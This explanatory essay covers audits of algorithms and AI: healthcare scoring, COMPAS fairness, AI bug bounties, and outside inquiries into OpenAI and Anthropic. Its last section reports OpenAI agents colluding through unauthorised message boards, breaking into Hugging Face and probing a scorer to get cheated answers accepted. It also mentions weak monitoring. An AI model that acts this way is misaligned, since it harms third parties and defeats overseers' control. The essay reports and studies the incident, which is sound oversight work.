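Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and use software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital. Because the hospital was a customer, the researchers had the algorithm's scores, its input data and the patients' later medical records, which is much more than outside testers usually get.

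The software did not use race. It scored patients by predicting how much each would cost the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the hospital spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and mistrust kept some Black patients from getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

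To find out how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients just above the qualifying score with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could override the software, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the disparity.

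The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. It worked with the researchers to test a new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure. The paper described wider changes only as a goal for a future version, so this trial result does not show that patients benefited.

The paper did not name the company, but New York's financial services and health departments did in a letter the day after publication. They told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, Impact Pro, to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The company welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" and pointed out that doctors also took part in the decision, according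 to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

UnitedHealth was right about the costs, but its reply was weak because hospitals had bought the software to find patients who needed help. That purpose made health the obvious standard and cost only a convenient way to estimate it, which is why the audit was persuasive.

### Sepsis alerts that missed most cases

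Researchers were also able to check a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because hospitals were customers. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

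Their main measure was the "area under the curve", the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents gave values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also reports these findings.

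Doctors had used the system daily without discovering this. Like the staff of a single Rite Aid store, they saw alerts one at a time, and measuring how often the model was wrong required the hospital's records as a whole.

Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Missing tuning may explain some of the false alarms, because a hospital can raise the score that triggers an alert. It does not explain the low area under the curve, which does not depend on that threshold. But the study covered only one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere.

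In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company now recommended training it on each hospital's own data, adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. The last change matters because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses those orders can look accurate while giving the doctor little new information.

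### Abuse images in a training set

The German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to sexual abuse images of children. Stanford largely wound down the research group the following year.

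Thiel could not open the suspicious files because possessing such images is a crime in the United States. He used LAION's own labels to pick out links that were probably unsafe, then used software to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. A Canadian child protection centre helped confirm the matches. The study identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008.

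These numbers are a minimum, because fingerprints can only match images that some authority has already catalogued, and many of the links no longer worked. Even a complete count might have been a tiny fraction of five billion, and it would not have shown how much the images influenced any model. These limits hardly mattered for the conclusion, since no one argued that a small number of abuse images was acceptable.

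LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular model trained on LAION's data, from the page where developers downloaded it. Neither step affected the copies that people already had. The audit was possible only because LAION had published its list, and outsiders cannot examine training data this way when a company keeps it secret.

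### Audits of newer systems

Recent auditors have studied systems that write a new answer each time, which makes it less obvious what counts as an error. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Desheng Hu, Joachim Baumann and colleagues collected the answers that Google Search displayed for 1,508 real questions about pregnancy and baby care. Some pages showed both an AI-written overview and a featured snippet, which is an extract from a website, and on a third of those pages the two were inconsistent. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

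Few would dispute that the first finding is a problem, since a parent cannot follow two pieces of contradictory advice. Whether the second is a problem depends on how often a search engine should refer people to a doctor, which the auditors had to decide for themselves. Google can also change its answers at any time, so the percentages describe the period of the test and may already be out of date.

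Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics used a design that avoids some of these problems. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), he took the case notes of 617 people receiving social care from an English council, made copies that changed only the person's gender, and had several AI models summarise both versions. Gender was therefore the only plausible explanation for a consistent gap between the summaries. Google's Gemma tended to describe men's health problems in more serious terms than women's, using words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

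Google pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma and that a third was already available. By then, English councils were using AI to summarise care notes, but the public did not know which models they used. Rickman could therefore show that a model had a bias that might affect people's care, but not that it had done so.

### The COMPAS dispute

In all of these cases, better evidence at least narrowed the disagreement. It did much less to narrow the disagreement over COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts reoffending. American judges have consulted COMPAS when deciding on bail and sentences.

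Journalists started the dispute over COMPAS, though academics explained it. In May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, based on the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked whether each person faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. The program's mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones.

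Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a score needs to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, and defendants with the same COMPAS rating were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Among those rated medium or high risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both sets of figures came from the same data and both were correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why they could not both come out equal. For any group of people,

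FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend. This was Northpointe's measure.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the program had rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the program had rated high risk. This was ProPublica's main complaint.

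The formula follows from counting. If a fraction p of the group reoffends and the program flags 1−FNR of them, correct flags make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the false flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1−p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a program rates two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 35% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 325 of them and, because 40% of its flags are wrong, also flags about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 43%. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The program flags 260 of them and about 173 of the 600 who do not, or 29%. The program treats the groups identically by Northpointe's standard,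 yet people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second.

Equalizing the false positive rates would leave either the false negative rates or the PPVs unequal. To raise the second group's false positive rate to 43% while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the program would have to miss only 2.5% of that group's reoffenders, while still missing 35% in the first. If it instead had the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, only 50% of flagged people in the second group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first, so a high rating would mean a different risk of reoffending in each group.

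The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program makes no mistakes. Neither was true in Broward County, where about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants faced new charges. More data would have made these percentages more precise but would not have removed the conflict.

The base rates themselves are open to question. The data recorded new charges rather than crimes, and if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference reflects policing. In a paper reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Joshua Loftus and colleagues make the related point that neither side's standard prevents a program from preserving a bias already in its data. This is a serious criticism of COMPAS, and research on policing could show how large the problem is. But the criticism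 supports neither ProPublica's standard nor Northpointe's, since both rely on the same records.

Evidence could also show whether the program was worth using. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that people recruited online did about as well with no legal training and only a short description of each defendant. A court might reasonably drop the program for that reason, but if it still wanted predictions, it would face the same conflict with a better program or with a human judge, whose errors are much harder to count.

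### Who chooses the standard

There are good arguments for each side's measure. Defendants who would never have reoffended have the most to fear from a high false positive rate, and it does little to help them if high ratings are equally reliable for every group. But a judge who interpreted the same score differently depending on race would be treating individuals differently because of their group. Possible victims have an interest in a low false negative rate. Weighing these interests is a political and legal decision that statisticians have no special authority to make.

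ProPublica and Northpointe could each publish a standard, but neither could make a court adopt it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had that kind of authority. In July 2016, it ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores as long as they did not base a prison sentence on them. It also required written warnings, including one that studies had questioned how the program rated minority offenders. The court did not say which error rates had to be equal, and COMPAS remained in use.

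US hiring guidelines adopted in 1978 treated a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it was below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Critics can dispute that threshold, but an auditor who finds a rate that is 60% of the top group's does not have to defend a personal idea of fairness. Most AI auditors have no such rule to apply. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues found few widely adopted standards for AI audits and recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined ones.

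In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services, which had investigated the Apple Card and written to UnitedHealth, set out expectations for insurers' use of AI. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that insurers must check that their AI does not unfairly discriminate between "similarly situated individuals", and must look for a less biased alternative if it has a disproportionate impact on a demographic group. A university team can test an insurer against that rule if it can get the data, but someone has to decide which customers count as similarly situated. In the Apple Card case, the couples who complained compared spouses who shared their finances, while the department compared people with similar credit histories.

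## What do bug bounties cover?

A bug bounty is an audit in which the company that pays for the reports chooses the standard. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and the largest AI developers now run them too.

### How a bounty works

A company that runs a bug bounty first publishes a scope, which lists the products outsiders may test, the flaws it will pay for and the methods it forbids. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it. The company then decides whether the flaw is real, new and serious. If it accepts the report, it pays according to severity and usually tries to fix the problem.

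The programme's terms also determine whether the public learns what participants find. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a paper from the Algorithmic Justice League, reports that companies typically have a right of non-disclosure. The platforms that run bounties earn their money from those companies and tend to favour them in decisions about publication.

Security researchers have another method, coordinated disclosure, which gives the company less control. The researcher still reports the flaw in private but sets a date for publishing it, whether or not the company has fixed it by then. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days. Many flaws also get a numbered entry in a public catalogue called CVE, so customers can check whether they are affected. Deadlines seem to get flaws fixed sooner. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated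 in 2010 that disclosure made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

AI has no equivalent system. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers who get past a model's safeguards have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer. A 90-day deadline is also harder to justify when the company has no complete fix for a flaw, because publishing the details may help attackers more than it helps users.

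### What companies will pay for

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found that 40% paid for reports, 16% had a formal policy for receiving reports but did not pay, and 36% had no channel for reports. The rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, and their policies differed on which ones counted.

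| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by studying its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hijacking a model with planted text (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting past a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

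The counts are small, but companies were clearly more willing to pay for flaws that threatened their systems, data and intellectual property than for harmful or false answers. They had some practical reasons. A security team can fix a faulty login page, but a chatbot's false answer may not recur when someone repeats the question, and no single repair will stop all such answers.

Another reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. That is a sensible test for a break-in, but it would miss the harm done by the sexualised images made with Grok. Users made those images in their own sessions, but the people harmed were those in the photographs.

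Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap is large even allowing for the incident database's heavy reliance on news coverage, which probably overstates the share of newsworthy harms.

### Twitter's contest and the DEF CON event

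Twitter tried to extend bounties to discrimination in 2021. In September 2020, users had noticed that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. The company's researchers confirmed the bias, and Twitter partly withdrew the software in May 2021. Twitter (2021) then released the code again and invited anyone to look for further harms during one week that summer.

The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the first-place winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the software favoured young, slim, light-skinned faces. Other prizewinners found that it rarely featured people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic in memes. Twitter's own study had concentrated on race and sex, so the contest produced new information for little money.

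Judging the entries was harder than judging security reports, because people disagree about what is harmful. Twitter gave extra points for biases that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of AJL objected that small groups, such as trans people, sometimes suffer the worst harms and that the rule discouraged people from studying them.

Twitter had begun withdrawing the software before the contest opened, so the contest did not cause the withdrawal. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, hoped to turn it into a permanent programme. Twitter broke up the team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

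In August 2023, Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, helped run a much larger event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. It was a public exercise in "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make a system fail. According to the organisers' data in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. They attempted 21 challenges on eight language models, and judges accepted 2,702 of their 6,384 submissions.

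Participants found it easier to get false information from the models than to make them break their rules. ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76% of submissions showing faulty mathematics and 61% of those with invented geography, but only 20% of those in which a model excused human rights violations. Models often went along with a false claim in a question, and an ordinary user could make such a claim by accident. The acceptance rates cover only attempts that participants thought good enough to submit, so they do not measure how often chatbots make such mistakes in normal use.

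The results also did not show which company had the worst model, because the data did not identify the companies behind the answers (OODA Loop, *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024). Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied systems with extra safeguards, so a ranking would have been unfair. But anonymity removed the pressure that seems to have worked on Microsoft, IBM and Megvii after the *Gender Shades* audit named them.

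### The programmes in 2026

OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. The security programme began in April 2023 and had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month, OpenAI (2026) opened the safety programme for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It pays for reports of attacks that hijack AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) and work at least half the time. It also pays for reports of flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information or let users get around account suspensions.

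OpenAI's public bug bounty programme for safety excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It also excludes answers that break OpenAI's content rules without a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Researchers can report other flaws that lead directly to user harm, and OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay. These flaws must have a specific remedy, so researchers may earn nothing for reporting one that nobody yet knows how to fix.

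The top reward in OpenAI's safety programme was $7,500 at launch (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). By November, OpenAI's bug bounty offered up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Anthropic has put more emphasis on jailbreaks. In an earlier round, it offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works consistently across many topics, against a safeguard it had not yet released. It mainly sought jailbreaks that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic invited reports of jailbreaks that could make its Fable 5 model useful for cyberattacks, and proposed a scale for grading their severity because the industry had none. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate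 disclosure programme for ordinary security flaws and directed researchers to its bounty.

Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take harmful actions, $15,000 for extracting sensitive data and up to $5,000 for lesser problems such as model theft. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000. Google sends complaints about harmful content to other channels. It had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products over about two years, which is small compared with the nearly $12 million it paid across all its bounties in 2024.

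Publication rules are less restrictive than AJL's general finding might suggest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that the security programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allowed some form of public disclosure, though OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content did not. The paper found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors.

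### Machine-written reports

Bounties depend on people who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and AI has made false alarms very easy to produce. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data for a vast number of devices and programs, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless AI-written reports.

Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried several remedies first. According to LWN, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts. Public shaming reduced the problem but didn't end it.

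AI can also find real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A project therefore cannot discard every report written with AI, and good reports add to its work too. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI published in October 2026 for dealing with flaws found by AI. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

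OpenAI and Google can hire more people to sort reports, which a volunteer project usually can't. But a large company can also limit its workload by accepting fewer kinds of flaws or demanding more proof. Demanding more proof would make discrimination the hardest flaw to report, since one bad answer rarely proves a pattern.

### A standard report for every affected company

A flaw in one model often exists in competitors' models too, yet a bug bounty informs only the company running it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a common system for reporting flaws that Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed in 2025. Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the AI system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, they would also state how often the bad answer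 appears.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report of a flaw to the affected developers, the companies that build on their models and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, as in software security. Under the proposal, companies would also extend their bounties from security to safety and trustworthiness, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

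Part of this system now exists in FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts. Its form requires as few as six answers, and the tool prepares one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations without such a tool could take a day or more.

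Sharing a report more widely would make it harder for one company to suppress it, but developers could still ignore it. FLARE-AI does not yet prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, although some of the organisations it works with can forward reports to the authorities.

### Flaws and harms

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has caused harm or loss, or violated a policy. A researcher working alone with an ordinary account can demonstrate many flaws. Showing that a system has harmed people usually requires evidence from those people or the company's records, which a bounty hunter has no right to obtain.

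Some bounties have nevertheless targeted harms already under way. AJL lists programmes at Google and Facebook for reporting abuse of people's data, and one at Rockstar Games for systematic errors in software that flagged players as cheats. Twitter's contest also exposed biases in software that had been cropping users' pictures since January 2018, although the entrants did not trace how those biases affected particular people. So participants can look for existing harm if the company asks them to.

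But none of the harms that journalists, campaign groups and academics uncovered in the cases above first became public through a bounty. Companies may have received reports of other harms and kept them private, but those reports would have helped the people affected only if the companies acted on them.

A company that pays for reports of flaws is mainly trying to protect its product, and it can stop paying at any time. An inspector's job is to check whether the company is meeting its obligations to other people, including in areas the company would rather leave alone. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to teenagers in distress. The company running the bounty can rule the problem out of scope, or pay for the report and quietly change the model. An inspector with legal powers could demand records showing how many teenagers had received the advice and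 when the company first knew.

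## Who investigates the leading AI developers?

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 began inside developers' test systems, where no customer, reporter or bounty hunter could see them. The developers held nearly all the records, so outsiders needed their permission to investigate. OpenAI gave permission after one such incident, and the investigators described the terms in detail.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

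In July 2026, OpenAI models running as agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that it was responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the following day.

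OpenAI then asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR tests AI models and assesses the risks they pose, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. They sent three people: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models.

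*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. Press accounts had instead described an attempt to steal the answers to a test. In their recorded reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

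### What OpenAI put out of scope

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI had already said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, partly because 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

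METR had published its own list of questions for such inquiries a day before the agreement. The agreement left out three topics from that list: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned repairs. A regulator would probably care most about these matters, since they determine whether the same thing will happen again.

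OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, addressing some of the same issues. According to Forlini, the report showed that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate, and OpenAI acknowledged in it that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But the investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so the public had only OpenAI's account of the safeguards and repairs.

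### How good the evidence was

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI's staff supplied data at their request. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196, which it had selected with a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

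They also tested whether this collection was complete by drawing 100 random messages from a copy of the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked small sections. This check would have shown if OpenAI had withheld a large share of the transcripts, but it could not detect gaps in the copy of the message board, which OpenAI also supplied.

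The extra visits let the investigators correct mistakes as well as fill gaps. Until the third visit, they thought a term that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the error might have gone into the published report.

The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not, for example, rerun the test with solvable problems to see whether the model still cheated. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a more thorough inquiry would include searching the training data for earlier incidents and running experiments that remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour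 changes.

Most transcripts were also extremely long, and in six days three people could read only a tiny part of them. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not mention that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive.

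Wijk and colleagues argue, surely correctly, that an inquiry of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI. They found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. This problem affects some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents hardly depends on the AI's judgment, since it closely matches the number of transcripts that the text search found, but the account of why the agents joined the attack depends on that judgment a good deal.

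### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of the inquiry and to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important that the text did not otherwise mention. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

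OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They explain in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a developer might not invite outsiders next time if this inquiry went badly for OpenAI. These considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. The investigators still stand by their claims and conclusions. They also think OpenAI was very forthcoming and set a strong precedent by bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was under way.

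The admission is to their credit, and few commercial auditors would print one like it, but readers cannot tell which sentences it applies to. What they admitted probably affected tone and emphasis more than numbers. Tone still matters when officials and reporters rely on the summary of a 91-page report to decide how alarmed to be.

Several critics argue that an inquiry on these terms cannot be independent, even if the investigators are honest. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though the companies that make them also have intellectual property to protect. Others object that the company under investigation chose the dates and questions, could redact the result and would decide whether to invite the investigators back.

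Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI take a more sympathetic view of METR but reach a similar conclusion. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The board can compel evidence and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. Arnold and Llerena would let the new body work with groups such as METR.

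The critics are right about the scope, because the investigators' honesty could not make up for the questions they weren't allowed to ask. But without METR's inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's description of the agents' behaviour, so the limited scope doesn't mean METR should have refused to investigate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that these models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also argues that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend.

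In October, METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

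The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, the case for their safety weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic would need to rely instead on better evidence about its safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they relied entirely on the internal report and did not examine Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

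Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer should give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that, under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

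On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic provided company hardware and workspace and gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and soon did so on a large scale.

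METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

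| Inquiry | What METR saw | Company's control over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board, talks with nine researchers | Redaction of non-public information | Most verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, some details of training and scale |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redaction | Nothing |
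| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The company with the strongest formal control, a veto, did not use it. The heaviest redactions came with some of the widest access. Three inquiries are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that wider access would lead to heavier redactions, because the more an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence is likely to be useful to a competitor.

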